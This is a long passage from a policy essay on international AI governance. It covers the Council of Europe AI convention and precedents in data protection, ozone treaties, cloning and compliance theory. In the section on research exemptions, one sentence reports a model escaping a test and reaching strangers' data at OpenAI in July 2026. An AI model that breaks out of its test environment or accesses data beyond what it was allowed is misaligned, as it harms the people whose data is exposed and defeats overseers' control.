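Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, as Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. It plans to focus on international law and rules that all countries can accept, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. The thresholds for severe risk would be an obvious agenda item, since ministers from 27 countries have already said they want them. This time the host could ask the ministers to name the officials who will write the proposals.

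## The Council of Europe's AI convention

Shared principles have led to one treaty devoted to AI. The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council, a human-rights organisation of 46 European countries, is separate from the European Union and best known for the European Court of Human Rights, where people can bring cases against member governments. The convention's explanatory report lists the OECD and UNESCO recommendations, the G7's Hiroshima code and the Bletchley Declaration among the texts that negotiators took into account.

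Governments turned non-binding principles into a binding treaty, but slowly. The Council's ministers first asked for a study in 2019, and the first ratification came in 2026. The treaty does not prohibit any AI system or use of AI.

The EU and eleven countries outside the Council took part in the negotiations, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Mexico. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a 2020 preparatory study gave three reasons for a framework convention: detailed obligations might be premature, rigid rules could obstruct innovation, and states would be more willing to join a treaty that left them some discretion.

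### What parties have to do

Suppose a city uses software to look for fraud in housing benefit applications, and refuses a woman's application because of the score the software gave her. If her country is a party to the convention, its government must have documented how the system works and how the city uses it. She must be able to get enough of this information to contest the decision, and she must be able to complain to an authority. The government must also have assessed the system's risks and, where appropriate, required tests before the city first used it. An independent body must oversee compliance with these requirements.

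The convention's duty to document applies only to AI systems that could "significantly affect" human rights, and a person affected by a decision can demand information only if the software "substantially informed" it. Each party to the convention decides what those words mean. If a city clerk glanced at the software's score and then read the whole file, the city could argue that the software had not substantially informed the decision.

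Article 5 of the convention requires parties to take measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and the independence of judges. They must also seek to protect people's access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. A government that spread deepfakes of its opponents would plainly break this rule, but because parties only have to seek to prevent such uses, one that did very little about deepfakes from abroad could argue that it had complied.

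Most of the duties require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures, so existing laws may be enough. The explanatory report adds that the measures can include guidance and other steps that are not legally binding, and that the treaty creates no new human rights. A country with good data-protection and anti-discrimination laws might therefore join without changing much.

Stoyanova finds that the negotiators lowered the level of protection from draft to draft, but argues that abstract wording does not necessarily weaken the obligations. Parties must keep AI consistent with human-rights law, and courts can make that law more precise over time. This argument is reasonable for the 46 countries under the Strasbourg court, but much less convincing for the United States, Canada or Japan, where no international human-rights court can hear such a case.

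### Companies, security and research

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each party declares whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. The explanatory report says these may include voluntary measures.

Three signatories had made declarations by late October 2026, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl. Norway will apply the convention's obligations to private companies, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose to take other appropriate measures instead. A bank that uses AI to refuse loans could therefore have binding duties in Norway but only a voluntary code to follow in Ukraine,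 even though both countries would be complying with the same treaty.

The choice was a concession. The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the civil-liberties group Statewatch published, covered public and private actors equally. By December 2023, negotiators had three competing versions of the clause (Council of Europe, 2023). The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* explains that the final approach was meant to attract as many signatories as possible by addressing American concerns about binding obligations for companies, which other countries shared. It also says the US Senate is unlikely to ratify any major new human-rights treaty. If so, the negotiators weakened the rules for every party to attract the United States, which will probably never join.

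The treaty excludes national defence entirely. Parties also do not have to apply it to AI that protects their national security interests, although other human-rights law still applies. The treaty does cover ordinary policing, so it applies to a police force that uses face recognition to find a thief, but not to an intelligence agency that uses the same software on a foreign spy. Surveillance of a protest is harder to classify, because a government could call the organisers a security threat and treat the surveillance as exempt, and the treaty gives no outside body the power to overrule the government.

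The treaty exempts research until a developer makes a system available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. A very large training run would normally not be covered, whatever the model might later be able to do. A test from which a model could escape and reach strangers' data, as happened to OpenAI in July 2026, might be covered. Even then, a party that had chosen voluntary measures for companies would have little to enforce.

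### How a list of bans became a duty to think about bans

Article 16(4) is the convention's only provision on prohibitions. It requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban", or another suitable measure, where it considers a use of AI incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Almost every part of that sentence leaves the decision to the party. The party has to assess a ban but does not have to impose one. It decides for itself which uses are incompatible, as the explanatory report confirms, and it can choose a milder measure for them. The provision covers only uses, not dangerous capabilities or large training runs. The explanatory report also advises states to consider a ban only for an unacceptable risk, to look for ways to reduce the risk first, and to review any ban so that they can lift it later.

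Governments could reach different conclusions about live face recognition at demonstrations and all comply with Article 16(4). One might conclude that it deters people from protesting and ban it, another might accept it with a judge's approval, and a third might find it fully compatible with human rights. But a government that found the practice incompatible with human rights and allowed it anyway would probably violate Article 4, which requires parties to keep AI consistent with their human-rights obligations. A government that is reluctant to ban the practice therefore has a good reason not to find it incompatible.

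The first draft was very different. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) show how the wording changed.

| Version | Provision on bans |
|---|---|
| June 2022 | A ban on public authorities using biometrics to identify people, categorise them or infer their emotions; a ban on harmful social scoring for access to essential services; a ban on other uses by authorities that are incompatible with democratic values |
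| January 2023 | Parties must make it legally possible to ban certain applications |
| July 2023 | Parties must set up mechanisms for a ban or other appropriate measures |
| December 2023 | The same wording, with the whole article in square brackets |
| Final text, 2024 | Parties must assess the need for a ban or other appropriate measures |

The committee's chair dropped the list of bans from the second draft, about six months after the first. The list was poorly written. The first ban contained no exceptions, so taken literally it would have ended face recognition at passport gates. Negotiators could have narrowed it instead, as the EU did with its own ban on live face recognition by police.

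The public record does not show which governments wanted the bans removed. Stoyanova notes that the plenary documents give no insight into states' positions and that the drafting sessions were confidential. *The CoE Convention on AI, Human Rights, Democracy*, by the American advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy, cites a Euractiv report that the United States opposed publishing the first draft. Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence* quotes anonymous Euractiv sources, who said that Washington had pressed the Council's secretariat to accept a closed drafting group, and that the secretariat gave in because it wanted an American signature. These reports concern procedure and do not prove that the United States removed the bans. The EU also had a motive, since it was negotiating the prohibitions in its AI Act until December 2023 and would not have wanted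 a treaty to settle them first.

PACE, the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, offered a less suspicious explanation, attributing the general and abstract wording to the need to accommodate different legal and political systems. That probably explains some of the vagueness, but not why countries that all call themselves democracies could not name any unacceptable use, even the social scoring that UNESCO's members had already agreed to reject.

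### Signatures and ratifications

Some web pages wrongly report that the convention has been in force since November 2025. For example, an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) gives 1 November 2025 as the date and names the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified. The Dutch database shows that the United Kingdom and Norway have only signed, and that France has not signed in its own name.

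By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention, but only the EU had ratified it. Fifteen of the states belong to the Council of Europe, and the others are the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. The European Parliament approved ratification in March by 455 votes to 101, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the EU ratified the convention in Chișinău on 15 May, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced.

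The convention enters into force after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council. The EU counts as one of the five but is not a member state, so the convention still needs at least four more ratifications, three of them from member states. A waiting period of at least three months follows, so the convention cannot enter into force before February 2027, even if several countries have ratified it since October.

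The three members will probably have to come from the 19 outside the EU. The 27 EU countries make up more than half of the Council's membership, but none has signed separately. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) notes that the AI Act fully harmonises the EU's rules on AI, which is presumably why the EU acted for all of them. Of the 19 other members, 15 have signed, from the United Kingdom and Switzerland to Andorra and San Marino, and four have not (Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye).

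A two-year delay is not unusual for a treaty, but the framework form was supposed to make states more willing to join. So far only the EU has ratified the convention, which changed very little there because the EU's own law already goes further. It would matter more in countries without a general AI law.

### What the Conference of the Parties can compel

A Conference of the Parties will oversee the treaty once it is in force. Each party must report to the conference on how it applies the treaty to public authorities and companies, first within two years of joining and then periodically. The conference can discuss the reports, recommend how to interpret the treaty, propose changes and help settle disputes.

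It cannot compel a party to do much else. It has no inspectors and cannot impose fines, order a government to stop using a system, or hear complaints from individuals. Its recommendations are not binding, although according to the explanatory report, parties are expected to take them into account in good faith. If two parties disagree about what the treaty means, they must negotiate or find another peaceful solution. The first draft mentioned arbitration and the International Court of Justice, if both sides agreed, but the final text does not. A party can leave with little more than three months' notice.

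Most enforcement will therefore happen within countries. Each party must have at least one independent oversight body with the powers and resources it needs. This could work well where regulators and courts are already strong. Where they are weak, the government would be reporting on itself to a conference of other governments, which could check the report only by asking campaigners and journalists.

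The convention could lead to common red lines in several ways, although none would be quick. The Council's ministers must approve an amendment and every party must accept it, so one country could block it. A protocol is more promising because governments that disliked a ban could stay out without stopping the others, and the preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues. A protocol against social scoring would add almost nothing in the EU, which already bans the practice, but it could create a new obligation for Switzerland, Canada or Japan. However, the states with the fewest rules of their own may be the least willing to sign.

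The conference could also make Article 16(4) more useful without changing it. The conference decides the format of the national reports, so it could ask each party which uses of AI it had assessed, what it had decided, and why. If 12 of 15 parties reported rejecting emotion recognition in schools, negotiators would have a realistic subject for a protocol, and the other three governments would have to explain their positions.

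The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg may prohibit some AI practices before the convention does. In 2023 it ruled that Russia had violated a peaceful protester's rights by using face recognition to identify him and then to arrest him in the Moscow metro. Stoyanova notes that the court regularly draws on other treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, so it could draw on the AI convention too. Court rulings can forbid particular practices, and the countries concerned are legally bound to comply. But rulings come years after the harm, and Russia, which the Council had expelled in 2022, had little reason to obey.

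### A club of democracies or everyone?

China did not take part in the negotiations, and joining now would be difficult. After the treaty enters into force, the Council's ministers can invite other countries to join, but only if every party agrees. China would also have to accept duties to protect judicial independence and the separation of powers, both of which its leaders openly reject. A treaty that included China would almost certainly have to leave out those duties.

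The choice is partly between a strong treaty with few members and a weak one with many, but the existing texts show that it also matters whether a promise is binding.

| Text | States covered | Binding? | Bans it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | 193 | No | Social scoring and mass surveillance |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | 20 signatories, and the EU for its 27 members | For its parties, once in force | None |
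| EU AI Act | 27 | Yes, with fines | Nine practices |

UNESCO's nearly universal text includes bans that the Council of Europe's treaty among democracies leaves out. China could accept UNESCO's ban on mass surveillance because nobody can enforce it. The democracies were writing a binding treaty, so they had to consider what their own police and companies would lose. Limiting a treaty to democracies makes it easier to mention judges and elections, but does not remove the disagreement between Europe and the United States about regulating companies.

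Starting with a club lets its members act without waiting for China or Russia, and they can add others later. The Council's 2001 convention on cybercrime grew this way, from a mostly European treaty to one with around 80 parties, including the United States and Japan. A club with large markets also has some influence over foreign companies that want to sell there.

The Council's cybercrime treaty also shows what can go wrong. Russia and China never joined it, and Russia pressed for a UN treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. Human-rights groups criticised the UN text for giving governments broad powers to collect people's data with weak safeguards. Supporters of a club can take this as a warning about universal treaties on subjects where governments disagree about rights. Those who favour a universal treaty can reply that excluded states may write their own rules instead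 of accepting the club's. China's new World AI Cooperation Organization could become a forum for writing such rules.

Including all countries from the start also makes an agreement more legitimate. Neither India nor any African country helped negotiate the Council's AI convention, yet its preamble calls for a "globally applicable" framework. Governments that had no part in writing the rules have less reason to adopt them, particularly if their main concern is access to the technology. Above all, an agreement without China cannot stop developers there from building a dangerous model. If the United States does not ratify, the convention will not cover most American developers either.

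The better starting point therefore depends on the red line. For surveillance, social scoring and AI in courts, a club of like-minded states makes more sense, because its members benefit even if nobody else joins, and because a text that China would accept might make such practices look legitimate. CAIDP notes that the committee preparing the convention wanted members from other regions only if they shared the Council's standards. Negotiators of a protocol could apply that condition more strictly and write the bans first, letting hesitant governments join later. A club is a poor place to start for limits on self-replicating models or AI help with biological weapons. Those limits need the United States and China, and the two countries can both want them without agreeing on judicial independence.

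## Data protection, ozone and human cloning as precedents for step-by-step agreement

Governments regulated data protection and ozone-depleting substances in steps, starting with general principles and later adopting detailed binding obligations. Efforts on human cloning began with a prohibition that almost every government said it supported, but governments never agreed on a UN treaty.

### How data protection law spread

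The OECD's privacy guidelines of September 1980 are not legally binding and contain eight principles. An organisation should, for example, collect personal data fairly, state what it will use them for, keep them secure, and let people see and correct their own records. Four months later, the Council of Europe opened for signature Convention 108, a binding treaty with much the same principles. In 1995 an EU directive required every member state to pass a data-protection law and set up an independent regulator. The GDPR, which the EU adopted in 2016 and has applied since 2018, replaced the national versions with a single text. It allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

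By March 2025, 172 countries had a data privacy law, according to Greenleaf's *172 countries with data privacy laws*. Sweden passed the first national one in 1973. An average of 3.3 more countries have done so each year since then, and 5.4 a year since 2020. Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey's *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries* counts fewer, probably because it includes only comprehensive laws.

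Sweden, West Germany and France had already passed data protection laws when the OECD issued its guidelines. The OECD acted partly because it feared that differing national laws would obstruct the flow of data between its members. The guidelines gave later legislators a common model, much as the OECD's definition of an AI system did.

The EU directive came 15 years after the guidelines, and the count of 172 countries with privacy laws came 45 years after them. Europe has moved faster on AI than it did on privacy, as the AI Act came five years after the OECD's AI principles. But if AI laws take as long as privacy laws to reach 172 countries, they will do so in 2064.

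Conditions on data transfers probably did more than the principles to spread the rules. Under the 1995 directive, personal data could flow freely from the EU only to countries whose protection the European Commission judged adequate. Without that approval, a Spanish bank that wanted a company in Uruguay to answer its customers' calls would need special contract clauses or another safeguard, and might find it easier to hire a company in Portugal. Uruguay passed a law on the European model in 2008 and the Commission approved it in 2012, so the bank can now send data there much as it would to Portugal.

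The think tank CEPA finds that countries copied European privacy rules partly because they shared Europe's concerns and partly to keep data flowing. Albania, which wants to join the EU, replaced its 2008 law in December 2024 with one that explicitly follows the GDPR. Such updates are now common, and Greenleaf (2025) judges in *Global data privacy laws 2025* that revisions of existing laws now matter more than first laws in countries that had none.

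Countries with similar data protection laws do not always protect people equally well. Recording Law's *World Data Privacy Laws* counts only 17 countries whose data protection the European Commission has approved. Some of the others may never have sought approval, but many have weak or inactive regulators. China's 2021 law borrows heavily from the GDPR but does little to restrain police surveillance. Data protection laws have harmonised the duties of companies much more than the conduct of states.

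### Data transfers to the United States

The United States helped write the OECD guidelines and accepted them in 1980, but it still has no general federal privacy law, only separate laws on subjects such as health records, credit reports and the files of federal agencies. *International & U.S. Data Privacy Laws and Regulations You Need to Know* counts 24 states with comprehensive consumer privacy laws by July 2026. The lack of a general federal law after 46 years is strong evidence that shared principles do not lead to binding rules by themselves.

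The EU could not simply cut off data transfers to its largest trading partner, so it made a special arrangement in 2000 for American companies that promised to follow European principles. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed how much data American intelligence agencies were collecting. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained about Facebook's transfers, and in 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck the arrangement down. The court struck down its replacement in 2020 because American surveillance went further than necessary and Europeans had no effective way to challenge it.

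The pressure had some effect. In 2022 President Biden ordered intelligence agencies to collect only what was necessary and proportionate, and created a review court for complaints from abroad. But a later president can revoke the order. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta, Facebook's owner, €1.2 billion and ordered it to suspend its data transfers to the United States. The Commission approved a third arrangement in July, before the suspension took effect.

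The threat of losing European data works best on countries that depend on the EU more than it depends on them. The United States and China now restrict data transfers too, but for different purposes. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) describes American limits on sending bulk sensitive data to "countries of concern" and a separate Chinese system for outgoing data. Transfer conditions once spread one set of rules, but they may now help to divide the world into blocs.

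A similar approach for AI would make access to advanced chips or a large market conditional on equivalent safety rules. That could persuade many middle-sized countries to adopt common tests, but it would be much less effective with the United States or China, whose rules matter most.

### The ozone treaties

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2* shows that governments agreed in the Vienna Convention of March 1985 to take "appropriate measures" and to cooperate on observation, research and the exchange of information. The convention set no limit on any chemical.

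Two months later, British scientists published their discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2018) credits this discovery and the 1974 warning with prompting governments to act. The discovery came too late to influence the convention, but it added urgency to the talks on the Montreal Protocol. Governments signed the protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole.

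The limits then became much stricter within five years.

| Agreement | Limit on the main CFCs in richer countries |
|---|---|
| Vienna, 1985 | None |
| Montreal, 1987 | Half the 1986 level by the end of the 1990s |
| London, 1990 | Zero from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | A quarter of the 1986 level from 1994, zero from 1996 |

Every country has since joined both treaties. The parties have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover around mid-century.

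### Why the ozone rules could become stricter

The protocol made it expensive to stay outside. The original text, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, required parties to stop importing CFCs from non-parties within a year of the protocol taking effect. Parties would later restrict imports of products containing CFCs, and would consider restricting products made with CFCs but not containing them. A country that stayed out and made refrigerators with CFCs therefore risked losing its customers in every member country. The parties could exempt a non-party that kept to the same limits and reported its data, so the restrictions were aimed at pollution more than at refusal to sign.

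It is hard to tell how many countries joined because of these restrictions, since money became available at about the same time. China and India, where demand for refrigerators was growing fast, stayed out at first. In 1990 the parties created a fund, paid for by richer countries, to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the fund over the next three years, including $335 million left unspent from earlier.

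Poorer countries also got ten extra years to comply with the main limits. The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, in its current version, states that their ability to comply will depend on effective financial help and technology transfer. If a poorer country cannot meet a limit because the help did not arrive, it can notify the secretariat. The other parties may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have considered the case. Many governments at the UN's AI dialogue in Geneva asked for computing power and skills. A similar bargain could offer these to governments that accept a red line.

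The protocol also lets parties tighten limits without a new treaty. If they cannot reach consensus, they can vote to adjust the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers. An adjustment needs two thirds of the votes, including a majority of the poorer countries and a majority of the richer ones. It binds every party without ratification, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that accept it.

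The original voting rule required the countries in the majority to account for at least half of all consumption, which favoured the largest users. An amendment reproduced by the Ozone Secretariat replaced that condition with the two separate majorities, so neither group can impose stricter limits on the other.

The first adjustments took effect in March 1991, a little over eight months after the London meeting, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). An AI treaty could use the same procedure to lower a compute threshold much faster than by collecting ratifications, but this might still be too slow. The secretariat must circulate a proposal six months before the meeting, and the decision normally takes effect six months after the parties receive it. Over those 12 months, the training compute needed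 for a given capability could fall 3-fold to 10-fold, so negotiators would have to set each threshold well below the level that worried them.

### Substitutes and measurements

Companies replaced CFCs with other chemicals they could sell, first HCFCs, which do less damage to the ozone layer, and then HFCs, which do none (International Ozone Commission, *World Ozone Day 2026*, 2026). DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and it expected to sell the replacements. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, so the parties agreed in Kigali in 2016 to cut those as well. Richer countries must reduce them by 85 percent by 2036.

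Companies could also comply with some AI red lines by selling a good substitute, such as a chatbot that cannot help make a biological weapon but is otherwise just as useful. Under a cap on training compute, they would have nothing comparable to sell in place of larger models.

Ozone scientists can also check governments' figures by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising when they should have been falling, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell again after the authorities there acted. Other countries could not detect a secret AI training run this way, because it releases nothing they could measure from their own territory.

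Even these checks have gaps. Measurements show more HFC-23, a by-product of making other chemicals, than countries report. At their November 2026 meeting, the parties asked for more analysis but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports the World Meteorological Organization's warning that scientists are losing the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery.

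The protocol also does not count chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, although some of these leak out. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) cites new research finding that these leaks, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

### A cloning ban that everyone supported

Cloning a baby and cloning an embryo for research begin the same way. A scientist replaces the nucleus of an egg cell with one from a body cell, and the egg develops into an embryo. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would place the embryo in a womb so that a child could be born. In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, scientists take stem cells from the embryo after a few days, which destroys it. They hope to use these cells to treat disease.

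Within a year of scientists in Scotland announcing the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997, the Council of Europe had opened for signature a protocol that bans creating a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. It entered into force in 2001. Negotiators left the hardest question, whether the ban covers embryos, to each country by letting it define "human being" in its own law. Even so, only about two dozen countries have joined. Britain and Germany have signed neither the protocol nor the biomedicine convention it belongs to.

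In 2001, France and Germany proposed a UN treaty that would ban only reproductive cloning. The United States, Costa Rica and many others wanted to ban research cloning too. They believed it destroys human life, and that once laboratories were making cloned embryos, it would be hard to stop someone from implanting one. Britain, China and others wanted to allow the research under strict controls. In November 2004, the General Assembly's legal committee gave up on a treaty and turned to a declaration.

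The Assembly adopted the declaration in March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions (United Nations, 2005). The text asks states to ban all types of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. This could mean that all human cloning is incompatible with dignity, or that states should ban only the incompatible forms. South Africa, which abstained, thought the ambiguity was deliberate and that research cloning was consistent with the text.

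Most countries that explained a vote against the declaration also said they opposed cloning babies. The two governments that had proposed the treaty split, with Germany voting for the declaration and France against. Norway prohibited both reproductive and research cloning, but voted against because the text did not have consensus. Singapore's representative complained that the original initiative had been "hijacked". Britain, China, South Korea and others said their policy on research cloning would not change.

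Better evidence could not have settled this dispute, because whether a few-day-old embryo deserves the protection owed to a person is a moral question. In the ozone case, governments could measure how much ozone was disappearing. Some proposed AI red lines raise questions similar to the one about embryos. Even after testing how often face recognition makes mistakes, governments would still have to decide how much privacy people should give up to help catch more criminals.

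The talks also failed because many governments would not ban reproductive cloning without also banning research cloning. From their point of view this made sense, since a narrower treaty might have made research cloning look acceptable and removed the pressure for a complete ban. But they ended up with no treaty. Campaigners who want to halt the development of superintelligence face a similar choice if governments offer them only a ban on self-replicating models.

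No one is known to have cloned a person. National laws and professional norms probably helped prevent it, but the technique is also unreliable and dangerous, and few people want it. The absence of cloned children is therefore weak evidence that a declaration can stop a technology that many people want.

### The gene-edited babies of 2018

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Children born after such editing can pass the changes on to their descendants. The Council of Europe's biomedicine convention had prohibited such changes since 1997, but China was not a party to it.

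Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. China later made it a crime to implant gene-edited or cloned human embryos. In 2019 a group of prominent scientists called for a moratorium in which each country would voluntarily promise not to allow such births for a fixed period. Governments did not negotiate a treaty, but the World Health Organization (WHO) convened an expert committee, which in 2021 recommended better oversight, a registry of research and ways to report misconduct.

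The response was fairly effective at punishing one person who almost everyone agreed had done wrong, but it came after the children were born. Several foreign scientists had known or suspected what He Jiankui was planning and did not stop him, which is a reason to give researchers a safe and obvious place to report concerns. An AI developer that crossed a line would be harder to punish if its government regarded it as a national asset.

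### What high compliance proves

In the early 1990s, several scholars observed that states mostly keep their treaties even though hardly anyone enforces them. They concluded that violations usually come from vague wording or a lack of money and skills, so governments should rely on advice, assistance and openness instead of punishment. The ozone fund fits this view well.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, objected that states choose which treaties to make, so they may keep their treaties because these require little more than they would have done anyway. They imagine a school district that cuts its orchestras' rehearsals, but whose orchestras play about as few wrong notes in concerts as those in a rival district that made no cuts. This doesn't show that rehearsals are unnecessary, because the orchestras that rehearse less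 may have switched to easier pieces. Downs and colleagues define the "depth" of cooperation as how much more a treaty requires of states than they would have done without it.

In their model of a trade agreement, countries that want a deeper agreement need stronger penalties for cheating. Two countries each start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to reduce them. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating. A cut of 5 percent holds if each country threatens to punish cheating for two periods, but even a threat to end cooperation forever can support a cut of no more than about 37 percent.

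Oil tankers are a real example. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but ships released three to thirty times the legal amount. Governments then required tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks, which kept it from mixing with oil. Ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. The new rule was easier to check, as supporters of openness would expect, but Downs and colleagues doubt that checks would have been enough without the threat of detention.

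Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, also separates compliance with a treaty from its effect on behaviour. For most of their history, the whaling treaties set quotas that roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch, so compliance looked nearly perfect but saved few whales. The Soviet Union may have exceeded even those quotas and falsified its figures. Conversely, a country that promises to halve its pollution and cuts it by only 30 percent has broken its promise but done more than a country that promised nothing.

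### Replies to the argument

The main reply is that a treaty can attract states that already intend to comply and still influence them later. Researchers have tested this on an International Monetary Fund rule under which countries promise not to restrict payments for things like imports. An earlier study by Beth Simmons found that accepting the rule made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, corrected for countries choosing whether to accept the rule and estimated the effect at 13 points.

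Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answer that most of the gap comes from other changes in the method. With the rest of von Stein's model unchanged, the correction reduced the estimated effect only from 16.4 to 12.9 points in the second year after a country's last restriction. They also used a different method, which compares similar countries, and got results close to the original estimate. So even the critical estimate leaves a real effect, although a rule on payments may be a poor guide to a ban on powerful AI.

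Simmons and Hopkins add that a government may change its behaviour before joining a treaty to be sure it can keep its promise. A cut in pollution just before ratification may therefore be partly due to the treaty. This matters for the ozone case, where Downs and colleagues treat the Montreal Protocol as shallow partly because most of the emissions cuts came before ratification. They also cite research concluding that polluters were already willing to make those cuts.

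The table applies the argument to the three cases.

| Case | What governments would probably have done anyway | What the agreements seem to have added |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Several European countries already had laws | A common model, and a commercial reason for others to adopt it |
| Ozone | Richer countries would have reduced some uses of CFCs | A faster and complete phase-out, including in poorer countries |
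| Human cloning | Most countries would have opposed cloning babies | A binding ban for the parties to the European protocol, and very little at the UN |

Downs and colleagues may be right about the first ozone limits, but their judgement looks much too harsh for the treaty as a whole. CFC use was still growing in China and India when they joined, so having to reduce it to zero by 2010 was a large change of course. The history supports the wider theory better, because these deeper cuts came with trade restrictions on non-members and financial help for members.

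The OECD's data protection guidelines called for little change in countries that already had privacy laws. The rules became more demanding as the EU added regulators, fines and conditions on data transfers, which also fits the theory. Cloning is harder to explain this way. A ban on cloning babies would have required almost no change in behaviour, so it should have been easy to agree on, but it failed because governments disagreed about what else to ban.

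Downs and colleagues also suggest that deep agreements may need to have few members, because reluctant states weaken the rules. The Montreal Protocol is a strong counterexample, because every country is a party to it. Its negotiators gave poorer countries more time and money to reach the same limit instead of weakening it for everyone. Downs and colleagues concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. For AI, that makes research into safer substitutes part of the diplomacy, because each substitute reduces what a government gives up by accepting a ban.
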